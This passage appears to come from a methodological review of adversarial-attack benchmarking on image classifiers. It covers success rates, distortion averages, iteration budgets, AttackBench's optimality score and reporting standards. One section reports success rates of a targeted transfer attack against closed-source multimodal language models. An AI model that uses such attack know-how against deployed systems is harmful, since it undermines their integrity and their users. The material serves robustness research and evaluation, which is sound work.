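| Attack | Seconds per iteration, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per iteration, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
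| JMA | 0.20–0.28 | 3.8–4.0 |
| LOTS | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| C&W | 0.57 | 0.92–1.00 |
| ECOC attack (largest budget) | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Each iteration of JMA and LOTS took more than ten times as long on MNIST as on traffic signs, while iterations of the ECOC attack were slightly faster. The slowdown is unexpected, because both networks have 16 outputs and MNIST images are smaller. It could be due to a difference in the programs or to other work running on the same machine. Because of the slowdown, JMA's advantage over the ECOC attack on MNIST is larger in iterations (a factor of 221) than in time (a factor of 82), whereas on traffic signs it is larger in time.

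The text and the tables also differ in one place, the running time of the ECOC attack on CIFAR-10. The text gives 557.86 seconds for the setting with a 99% success rate, but the table lists that time for a smaller budget with a 95% success rate and gives 2,173.31 seconds for the 99% setting. The table is more likely to be right, because the larger budget should take longer. Using the table's figure, JMA's fastest setting (1.20 seconds) is about 1,800 times as fast as the ECOC attack, instead of 465 times.

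The one-hour limit on each attack makes the success rate depend on hardware too, because a faster graphics card would complete more updates in that time. A limit on model passes would avoid this but would not count the time JMA spends on its constraint problem, which involves no passes. It therefore makes sense to report both running time and model passes, along with the hardware.

### Averages that leave out the failures

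Tondi and colleagues average the iteration counts over successful attacks only, which can make a weak attack look efficient. On CIFAR-10, MLA-LP has the lowest average in the table, 5 iterations. But it succeeded on only 4% of the images, so the average covers about eight of them and leaves out the iterations run on the other 192.

An attacker has to pay for the failures as well. If a successful attack costs cₛ on average and a failed one c_f, the cost per success is

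cₛ + c_f · (1 − ASR)/ASR

When JMA tried to flip all 20 labels on VOC2012 with a budget of 2,000 iterations, it succeeded on 26% of the images, with an average of 1,484 iterations. If each failure used up the whole budget, JMA ran about 7,200 iterations per success (1,484 + 2,000 · 0.74/0.26). At its speed in this test, that is more than two hours per success, compared with the 28 minutes in the table.

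The average iteration count over successful attacks also tends to rise with the iteration budget, even if the attack is no slower on any image. In the 20-flip test, JMA succeeded on six images (3%) with a budget of 1,000 iterations, taking 938 on average. Doubling the budget raised the average to 1,484 because the attack also succeeded on 46 harder images. If the first six took the same number of iterations as before, the other 46 took about 1,556 on average.

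For C&W-type attacks, the average iteration count may reflect the budget more than the difficulty of the task, because these attacks can keep running after they first reach the target to look for a smaller perturbation. On MNIST, the ECOC attack averaged 92, 489, 968 and 1,921 iterations with budgets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, more than 90% of the budget each time. JMA stops its main loop at the first success and runs only six more steps to reduce the distortion. Part of the gap in iterations therefore comes from different stopping rules. The iteration at which each attack first reached the target would be easier to compare.

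### Has the attack finished improving?

An attack has converged if a larger budget would no longer change its result. If the ASR is still rising at the largest budget tested, the reported value is a lower bound on what the attack can achieve.

The ten-flip test on VOC2012 shows this for ML-C&W. With a starting weight of 0.1, its ASR rose with the budget as follows:

| Iteration budget | ASR | Gain per extra 1,000 iterations |
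|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.5% | |
| 3,000 | 57.5% | 10 points |
| 5,000 | 72% | 7 points |

The gains were shrinking but still substantial when the test ended. JMA reached 88% in the same task, and ML-C&W might have matched that with a few thousand more iterations, or it might have levelled off first. The results show that JMA is better within these budgets, but not that ML-C&W is unable to reach the remaining targets.

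JMA had not converged in the 20-flip test either, where its ASR rose from 0% to 26% as the budget grew from 500 to 2,000 iterations. Someone who stopped at 500 might have concluded that the task was impossible. At a budget of 1,000, successful attacks took 938 iterations on average, which means that most succeeded just before the limit and others would probably have succeeded soon after it.

For most other tasks, Tondi and colleagues found that JMA gained nothing from more than 200 iterations. They allowed LOTS 2,000 iterations and treated its search as finished when the new loss was close to the average of the last ten. LOTS met this condition within 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Its 40% success rate on the ECOC traffic signs is therefore unlikely to improve much with more iterations, unlike ML-C&W's 72% on VOC2012. However, a stable loss does not prove that no adversarial example exists,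 because the search may be stuck.

The same budget can also allow very different amounts of movement. After each miss, JMA moves the image by a Euclidean distance equal to the step size. Before the final jump, 200 updates can therefore move the image by at most 2 with a step size of 0.01, but by up to 120 with a step size of 0.6. On the one-hot traffic-sign network, increasing the step size from 0.01 to 0.6 raised JMA's ASR from 45% to 98% and reduced the average number of iterations from 66 to 16. The low ASR with the smaller step size may therefore be a result of the budget, and a fair test would allow more updates.

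### More iterations in transfer attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker can check after each update whether the image has reached the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker often learns only at the end whether the image works on the victim network. More iterations may strengthen features that both the surrogate and the victim detect, or they may fit the image to peculiarities of the surrogate. Qin and colleagues compare the second effect to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

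Early studies of transfer attacks often ran them for too few iterations. Zhao, Liu and Larson found in 2021 that simple iterative attacks could transfer to a chosen target class fairly well if they ran for many more iterations and used a loss based on the target's logit. According to Qin and colleagues, these attacks did better than more elaborate ones that manipulate a network's internal features.

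In 2023, Suya and colleagues examined the effect of the attack budget. Studies of untargeted attacks usually allowed ten iterations, and one of the few studies of targeted attacks had used 40. When Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 100 iterations, most were still improving after 40. They then gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images. The success rate of MIDI-FGSM rose from less than 20% at the usual stopping point to nearly 80%, in less time than a more complex attack needed for 40 iterations.

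Comparing attacks at equal running time also changed the ranking of MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM. MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind after the same number of iterations, but it ran nearly twice as fast, so it was ahead after the same amount of time. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off and comparing them by how much computation they take. They chose to measure this by running time rather than a count of operations, but acknowledge that both have advantages.

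Their results also show why this advice is hard for an attacker to follow. The success rate on the surrogate reached 100% almost immediately, while the rate on the victim was still low, so an attacker who stopped then would have stopped too early. Waiting for the surrogate loss to settle doesn't always work either. In an untargeted test on a network trained to resist attacks, the success rate peaked after about ten iterations, but the surrogate loss kept changing until the end of the run. A researcher who knows the victim's answers can pick the best iteration afterwards, but a real attacker may have no way to find it.

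The number of iterations also affects attacks on commercial systems. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested a targeted transfer attack on six models that describe images in words, two each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For each model, they used 100 pairs of an original image and a target image. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o scored the similarity between the model's descriptions of the attacked image and the target image at 0.5 or higher out of 1.

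| Iterations | Average ASR over six models |
|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% |
| 300 | 85.5% |
| 400 | 82.5% |
| 500 | 84.5% |

Going from 100 to 300 iterations raised the ASR on all six models, and the average gain of 16 points is too large to be chance. The later changes are much less certain. The ASR fell on every model from 300 to 400 iterations, but the average drop was three points, or 18 of 600 outcomes. If all the outcomes were independent, a drop this large would have a p-value of about 0.16. The six declines are not independent evidence if the same images caused them. At 500 iterations, the ASR was higher than at 300 on two models, the same on one and lower on three. The results fit a plateau after about 300 iterations at least as well as a peak at 300.

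Jia and colleagues kept 300 iterations as their default because more iterations required more computation and brought no consistent gain. That default is reasonable for this attack but may not suit others. Each iteration of this attack runs several altered copies of the image through five surrogate networks, so 300 iterations involve far more model passes than 300 iterations of a simple attack.

The success rates also depend on the images. With 300 iterations, the same attack had an average ASR of 85.5% on 100 pairs but 75.0% in the main comparison, which used 1,000 pairs per model. Two rival attacks also scored about ten points lower on the larger set, so the smaller set was probably easier. The table is therefore better evidence of how the ASR changes with the number of iterations than of how often the attack succeeds.

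## Comparing attacks when the metrics disagree

The attack with the higher ASR often has the lower average PSNR, even if it needs less distortion on every image where both attacks succeed. This happens because papers usually average distortion over successes only, so each attack's average covers a different set of images.

Tondi and colleagues ran C&W against their ECOC traffic-sign network with five settings, and the results show the problem clearly:

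| Budget (weights × updates) | Starting weight | ASR | Images in the average | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.0001 | 8% | 16 | 49.38 dB |
| 5 × 200 | 0.0001 | 11% | 22 | 48.02 dB |
| 5 × 500 | 0.0001 | 12% | 24 | 47.42 dB |
| 5 × 500 | 0.01 | 21% | 42 | 42.12 dB |
| 10 × 2,000 | 0.1 | 31% | 62 | 39.77 dB |

The smallest budget's PSNR is almost 10 dB better than the largest budget's, but that figure covers only the 16 of 200 images on which the attack succeeded, probably the easiest ones. Suppose the largest budget succeeded on the same 16 images with the same distortion. Its other 46 successes would then have a PSNR of about 36 dB if the table averages PSNRs, or about 39 dB if it averages MSEs. The smallest budget has no distortion figure for those 46 images because it failed on them.

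The starting weight probably helps to filter out the hard images. In the search that Zhang and colleagues describe, the weight on reaching the target grows tenfold after each failure, so five tries can reach a weight of 1 if they start from 0.0001 and 100 if they start from 0.01. If the C&W runs worked the same way, the weight in the first three settings would stay too low for images that need a large change. PSNR drops most, from 47.42 to 42.12 dB, where the starting weight rises and the budget stays the same.

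More computation can also raise the average PSNR. On the same network, increasing the updates per weight from 100 to 500 raised the ECOC attack's ASR from 35% to 43% and its PSNR from 43.42 to 44.45 dB. The PSNR average covers only successful attacks, so extra updates can raise it by shrinking perturbations and lower it by adding harder images that need larger ones. The first effect was probably larger here.

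### Fairer averages

Take five images and two attacks, A and B. The numbers are root mean square changes in levels.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | fails | fails | fails |
| Attack B | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

B is at least as good as A on every image, but its average over successful attacks only is 4.3 levels, compared with 1.5 for A. Several methods can correct this discrepancy.

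One way is to average only over the images on which both attacks succeed. Here these are images 1 and 2, where A averages 1.5 levels and B averages 1.25. The drawback is that this covers only images the weaker attack can handle, and there may be few of them. If two attacks have success rates of a and b, both succeed on at least a + b − 1 of the images. JMA at 98% and C&W at 31% therefore both succeed on at least 58 of 200 traffic signs, but two attacks with an ASR of 40% may have no successes in common.

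Another option is to count each failure as infinite distortion and take the median over all images. B's median is then 4 levels, while A's is infinite. The median is the distortion at which the attack has succeeded on half of the images, so it is finite only if the ASR is above 50%. Weaker attacks can be compared at a lower percentile. For example, C&W's best setting on the traffic signs has an infinite median but a finite 25th percentile.

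Both methods need results for individual images. Readers who have only a published table can look for settings with nearly the same ASR, which at least makes the averages cover equally many images:

| Task | Attack | ASR | PSNR | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ECOC | JMA | 93% | 39.1 dB | 18 |
| | ECOC attack | 93% | 37.2 dB | 2,313 |
| Traffic signs, ECOC | ECOC attack | 40% | 44.2 dB | 305 |
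| | LOTS | 40% | 39.2 dB | 98 |
| Traffic signs, one-hot | JMA | 81% | 37.9 dB | 7 |
| | C&W | 82% | 41.0 dB | 1,885 |

JMA beats the ECOC attack on both distortion and time. On the one-hot network, C&W's MSE is about half of JMA's, but it takes about 250 times as long. Two attacks with equal success rates can succeed on different images, so a 1 dB gap in PSNR between them means little, while a 5 dB gap is harder to attribute to the difference in images.

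### Ten flips on VOC2012

The test with ten random flips on the Inception-v3 network is the hardest case to call, because each attack wins on some of the metrics. These are the two best settings of each attack:

| Attack | ASR | bASR | PSNR | Iterations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMA, step size 0.5 | 88% | 98.1% | 35.66 dB | 245 | 278 |
| JMA, step size 0.1 | 56% | 88.9% | 43.61 dB | 312 | 397 |
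| ML-C&W, 5,000 iterations allowed | 72% | 95.6% | 44.74 dB | 776 | 2,184 |
| ML-C&W, 3,000 iterations allowed | 57.5% | 93.3% | 44.81 dB | 582 | 1,461 |

At its best setting, JMA has a success rate 16 percentage points higher than ML-C&W's and is almost eight times as fast. However, ML-C&W's MSE is about one-eighth of JMA's, with a typical change of 1.5 levels instead of 4.2.

JMA's extra distortion seems to come mainly from its large step size, although its average also includes at least 32 images that ML-C&W failed on. Those images could explain the whole distortion gap if JMA matched ML-C&W on the other 144 and the extra 32 had an average MSE equivalent to about 29 dB. This is unlikely, because with the same step size but only 200 iterations, JMA succeeded on just 31% of the images, presumably the easier ones, and its PSNR was still 35.60 dB. ML-C&W had a PSNR of 45.09 dB at almost the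 same ASR (29.5%).

With a step size of 0.1 for JMA, most of the distortion gap disappears. JMA has an ASR of 56% at 43.61 dB, close to ML-C&W's 57.5% at 44.81 dB, and takes about a quarter of the time. However, ML-C&W's bASR is more than four points higher. Its failed attacks leave 3.1 wrong bits on average, compared with 5.0 for JMA, so ML-C&W is better than JMA at this step size for an attacker who benefits from partial success. The small steps may leave JMA far from the target when its iterations run out, since its failures at a step size of 0.5 leave only 3.3 wrong bits.

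Raising JMA's limit from 200 to 500 iterations at a step size of 0.1 increased its ASR from 6% to 56%. The most useful setting would be a higher limit at that step size, but Tondi and colleagues' table doesn't include one. With 1,000 or 2,000 iterations, JMA might have matched ML-C&W's ASR at a similar distortion, which would have mostly resolved the conflict between the metrics.

Discarding every setting that is worse than another on all metrics hardly helps here. Of the 12 settings listed for the two attacks, ten remain after a comparison on ASR, PSNR and time. One of these is JMA with a step size of 0.05, which has the highest PSNR (48.16 dB) but succeeded on only two images.

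JMA with large steps is therefore better if the attacker can accept a change of about four levels or has little time. ML-C&W is better if the change has to stay near 1.5 levels and the attacker can wait half an hour per image.

On another network the same task produces no conflict. These are results for ten flips on ResNet-50, with the MSE converted to PSNR:

| Attack | ASR | MSE | PSNR | Seconds |
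|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMA, step size 0.1 | 94% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 43.2 dB | 26 |
| ML-C&W, starting weight 0.01 | 37% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 33.0 dB | 276 |
| ML-C&W, starting weight 0.5 | 59% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹ | 9.6 dB | 1,154 |

JMA has the best result on every metric. ML-C&W's best ASR also means very little, because at a PSNR of 9.6 dB a typical pixel changes by 85 levels, which would ruin any photograph. These images still count as full successes when ASR is measured with no limit on distortion.

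### Success at a distortion limit

Let dᵢ be the smallest distortion at which the attack reached the target on image i, or infinity if it failed. The success rate at a limit ε is

ASR(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[dᵢ ≤ ε]

In the five-image example, both attacks have an ASR of 40% at a limit of 2 levels. At a limit of 5 levels, A stays at 40% and B reaches 60%. The curve of ASR(ε) over all limits never falls, levels off at the unlimited ASR, and crosses 50% at the median.

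Zhang and colleagues drew such curves, with PSNR as the limit, to compare their ECOC attack with LOTS, because the two attacks share hardly any settings. On traffic signs, LOTS and C&W both levelled off at about 42%, far below the ECOC attack. On CIFAR-10, LOTS and the ECOC attack had almost the same curve, and on MNIST, LOTS was slightly better.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues) plots two curves for each attack, including targeted ones. One shows how success changes with the distortion limit, and the other shows how it changes with the attack's strength, such as the number of iterations. Together, the curves show where the metrics disagree. For example, an attack that needs little distortion but many iterations does well on the first curve and badly on the second.

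The area under the curve turns it into a single number. The area above the curve is easier to interpret, because up to a limit ε₀ it equals

(1/N) · Σᵢ min(dᵢ, ε₀)

This area is the average distortion over all images, with every failure counted as ε₀. For ε₀ = 10 levels, it is 6.6 for A and 4.3 for B, which ranks the attacks correctly. The result depends on ε₀, because a larger value gives failures more weight, and on the unit, because an area in decibels weights the images differently from one in levels.

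A published average can sometimes give a lower bound on ASR(ε). If the successes have an average MSE of M, at most a share M/L of them can have an MSE above L. Therefore

ASR at limit L ≥ ASR · (1 − M/L)

In the ten-flip test on Inception-v3, ML-C&W's average MSE was 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. At a limit of 40 dB (an MSE of 10⁻⁴), its ASR must therefore be at least 0.72 · (1 − 0.34), or about 47%. For JMA, the bound is 32% with a step size of 0.1, but there is no useful bound with a step size of 0.5 because the average MSE is above the limit. These bounds assume that the table's MSE values are true averages.

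### Attacks with different goals

How well an attack does at a given limit also depends on its objective. Cinà and colleagues distinguish two types. A fixed-budget attack, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), is designed to make the classifier as wrong as possible within a set limit on δ. A minimum-norm attack, such as C&W or JMA, searches for the smallest δ that works.

Fixed-budget attacks are designed to stay within a distortion limit, not to minimize distortion, so comparing attacks by average distortion is unfair to them. Comparing attacks at a single limit can be unfair to minimum-norm attacks, which may spend much of their computation shrinking perturbations that are already within that limit.

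Searching over limits makes the two types of attack comparable. In their benchmark, Cinà and colleagues run each fixed-budget attack ten times per image. They double the limit after a failure and halve it after a success until they bracket the smallest workable limit, then narrow the range. The ten runs share one computing budget, so each gets a tenth. Even so, APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, tied for first place on CIFAR-10 among attacks that limit the perturbation's Euclidean length.

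### What AttackBench measures

The benchmark, AttackBench, covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six code libraries and the original authors' code. Cinà and colleagues tested them on five CIFAR-10 networks and a subset on four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 model passes per image. All the attacks were untargeted. The AttackBench website lists 815 comparisons in total, but the article's breakdown adds up to 650.

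The main score, optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any attack in the benchmark found. For each image, the program takes the smallest successful distortion from the whole pool. These minimum values form an ideal curve, and ε₀ is the limit at which that curve reaches complete success. If ρ is the network's accuracy on clean images, the score is

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area of the attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area of the ideal curve)

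where each area lies under the curve of the network's remaining accuracy, 1 − ASR(ε). An attack that finds the best known perturbation for every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. Averaging over the networks gives the attack's global score.

With only A and B in the pool, ε₀ is 9 levels. B scores 100%. A scores (9 − 6)/(9 − 4.3) = 64%, although it succeeds on only 40% of the images.

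An attack's score depends on which other attacks are in the pool. Suppose a third attack matches B on images 1 to 4 but solves image 5 with 5 levels instead of 9. Then ε₀ drops to 6, and B's score falls from 100% to 92%. A's score rises from 64% to 72% because each of its failures now carries a smaller penalty. Scores from different versions of the benchmark are therefore not comparable, even for an attack that has not changed.

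The ideal curve also takes a lot of computation. For Euclidean length on CIFAR-10, it combines 42 implementations, which together could use up to 84,000 passes on each image. An attack that scores 95% with 2,000 passes therefore came close to the result of a search that could use up to 42 times as many.

Nearly all the attacks reach a high ASR if distortion is unlimited, so ASR barely separates them. The table shows the optimality of three attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, with distortion measured by the Euclidean norm. The ASR was at least 99.3% in every case.

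| Attack (library) | Undefended network | Network that obscures its gradients | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA (AdvLib) | 98.9% | 37.6% | 98.4% |
| PGD (AdvLib) | 78.5% | 70.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 67.2% | 0.9% | 50.0% |

DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes, however far it has moved the image. It succeeded every time on the network with obscured gradients, but its perturbations were far larger than necessary. ALMA, a minimum-norm attack, is close to the best known result on two networks and far from it on the third, so testing an attack on only one network can give very misleading results.

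Some of the published optimality scores are hard to believe. On the undefended network, the Torchattacks version of APGD scores 66.2% with an ASR of 5.2%. It averaged one forward pass and no backward passes, so it cannot have searched for anything, and its successes were presumably images that the network had already misclassified. Its score should be zero under the definition of optimality. Optimality scores for attacks with a very low ASR are best ignored.

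### The same attack in different libraries

C&W is the attack that most papers use as a reference, but its results depend heavily on the code. Cinà and colleagues tested five versions that minimise Euclidean length:

| Library | ASR, undefended | Optimality, undefended | ASR, adversarially trained | Optimality, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 100% | 96.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
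| Foolbox | 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 94.4% |
| CleverHans | 100% | 95.5% | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| ART | 99.5% | 84.8% | 61.2% | 68.8% |
| Torchattacks | 100% | 65.3% | 72.9% | 84.4% |

The ASR on the undefended network does not reveal a problem. On the adversarially trained network, a new attack with an ASR of 90% would beat ART's version of C&W by 29 points but lose to Foolbox's. Part of the reason is that the implementations use different amounts of computation. ART computes the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do, and the Torchattacks version stopped after about 200 updates on the undefended network.

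The largest drop was for APGD on CIFAR-10, with distortion measured by L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Global optimality fell from 90.9% with the original code to about 26% with ART, while ASR fell only from 100% to 98.8%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the drop in optimality to ART's extra random starts.

Restarts may not be the only cause, though. On the undefended network, ART scored 12% for L1 and the original code scored 96%, while for Euclidean length they scored 95.8% and 97.9%. If the extra starts were the only cause, the Euclidean gap should have been larger. The original code in the L1 test is a version of APGD designed for that measure, which could account for part of the L1 gap.

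An attack's original code can also perform much worse than another implementation. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% for Euclidean length and 39.1% for the largest single change, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The two versions use different loss functions by default. To show that a new attack is better than APGD, researchers should therefore run more than one implementation and compare against the best.

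### What carries over to targeted attacks

The curve and the optimality score work for targeted attacks if dᵢ is redefined as the smallest distortion that reaches the chosen target. All attacks then have to use the same image-target pairs, because an easier target can reduce the distortion more than a better algorithm would.

The limit ε₀ exists only if the ideal curve reaches 100%. In an untargeted test it usually does, because some attack nearly always succeeds on every image. But with 20 random flips on VOC2012, JMA succeeded on 26% of the images and ML-C&W on none, so the ideal curve would stop at 26% and ε₀ would not exist. For such tasks, researchers have to choose a limit in advance and report how many targets no attack reached.

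With 20 labels, a cap of 2,000 passes would allow JMA only about 95 updates, because each update needs at least 21 passes. JMA's successful attacks in the ten-flip test averaged about 240 updates. ML-C&W would also be short of computation, since a search over ten penalty weights would leave it 100 updates per weight. A targeted benchmark would therefore need a larger cap, or several caps.

The rankings may not hold for targeted attacks. An untargeted attack can move an image into whichever class is nearest, and DeepFool is designed to do this. The benchmark's results do not include a ranking for targeted attacks.

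Cinà and colleagues promised a continuously updated leaderboard when they published the benchmark in April 2025. Their July 2025 follow-up kept the same scores and still counted forward and backward passes together. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) scores groups of attacks that share one total budget of passes. It criticises the earlier method for testing attacks in isolation and for giving a weak or redundant attack as many passes as a strong one. A shared budget is more realistic because an attacker with 2,000 passes can divide them among several attacks but cannot give 2,000 to each.

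### One setting in two papers

At their largest budget, Zhang et al. and Tondi et al. agree on the ECOC attack's success rate on traffic signs but differ by 11 points on C&W's. Both also list the same four smaller budgets:

| Budget and starting weight | ECOC attack, Zhang and colleagues | ECOC attack, Tondi and colleagues | C&W, Zhang and colleagues | C&W, Tondi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
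| 5 × 100, 0.0001 | 40.3% | 35% | 7.0% | 8% |
| 5 × 200, 0.0001 | 45.6% | 40% | 8.6% | 11% |
| 5 × 500, 0.0001 | 53.3% | 43% | 11.3% | 12% |
| 5 × 500, 0.01 | 70.6% | 61% | 20.0% | 21% |
| 10 × 2,000, 0.1 | 93.3% | 93% | 42.3% | 31% |

At the smaller budgets, by contrast, C&W's rates agree to within 2.4 points between the two papers, while the ECOC attack's are 5 to 10 points lower in the later paper. No single correction, such as removing misclassified images, could produce this pattern.

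The 2020 network has 32 branches and the later one has 16. Having fewer separate branches should have helped C&W, but C&W did worse on the later network at the largest budget. Retraining and differences in code could also have affected the results, and the tables don't contain enough information to separate these effects.

The ECOC attack beats C&W at every setting in both papers, by 27 to 62 points. Anyone comparing a new attack with C&W on such a network should run both on the same copy, because the 42.3% and 31% figures depend on more than C&W itself.

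### What a results table needs

A reader can interpret a row in a results table only if the table or its caption gives this information:

- **Network:** the architecture, the output encoding, the accuracy on clean images and whether the weights are public.
- **Attack:** the library and version, every setting that differs from the default, and the number of restarts.
- **Images:** how many the researchers attacked, how they picked them and whether they left out misclassified ones.
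- **Targets:** the rule for choosing them and, for multi-label tests, the number of requested flips.
- **Success:** the required confidence margin, whether any iteration counts or only the last, and whether the test used saved image files.
- **ASR:** the number of successes as well as the percentage, and the rate at two or three distortion limits.
- **Bit-level success:** which bits count, and the score of an unchanged image.
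- **Distortion:** the formula, the pixel scale, the averaging method and the number of images in the average, plus the median with failures counted as infinite.
- **Cost:** model passes and seconds over all images, including failures, with the budget, any time limit and the hardware.

A file with one line per image would let readers calculate most of the results themselves, including those the researchers did not think of. AttackBench already stores such files, which identify each image by a hash, a short code computed from its pixel values. Other researchers can then check that they have the same images without anyone redistributing the dataset. Each line gives the distortion, the number of passes used and the running time. For targeted attacks, each line would also need the target and the number of bits still wrong when the attack ends.
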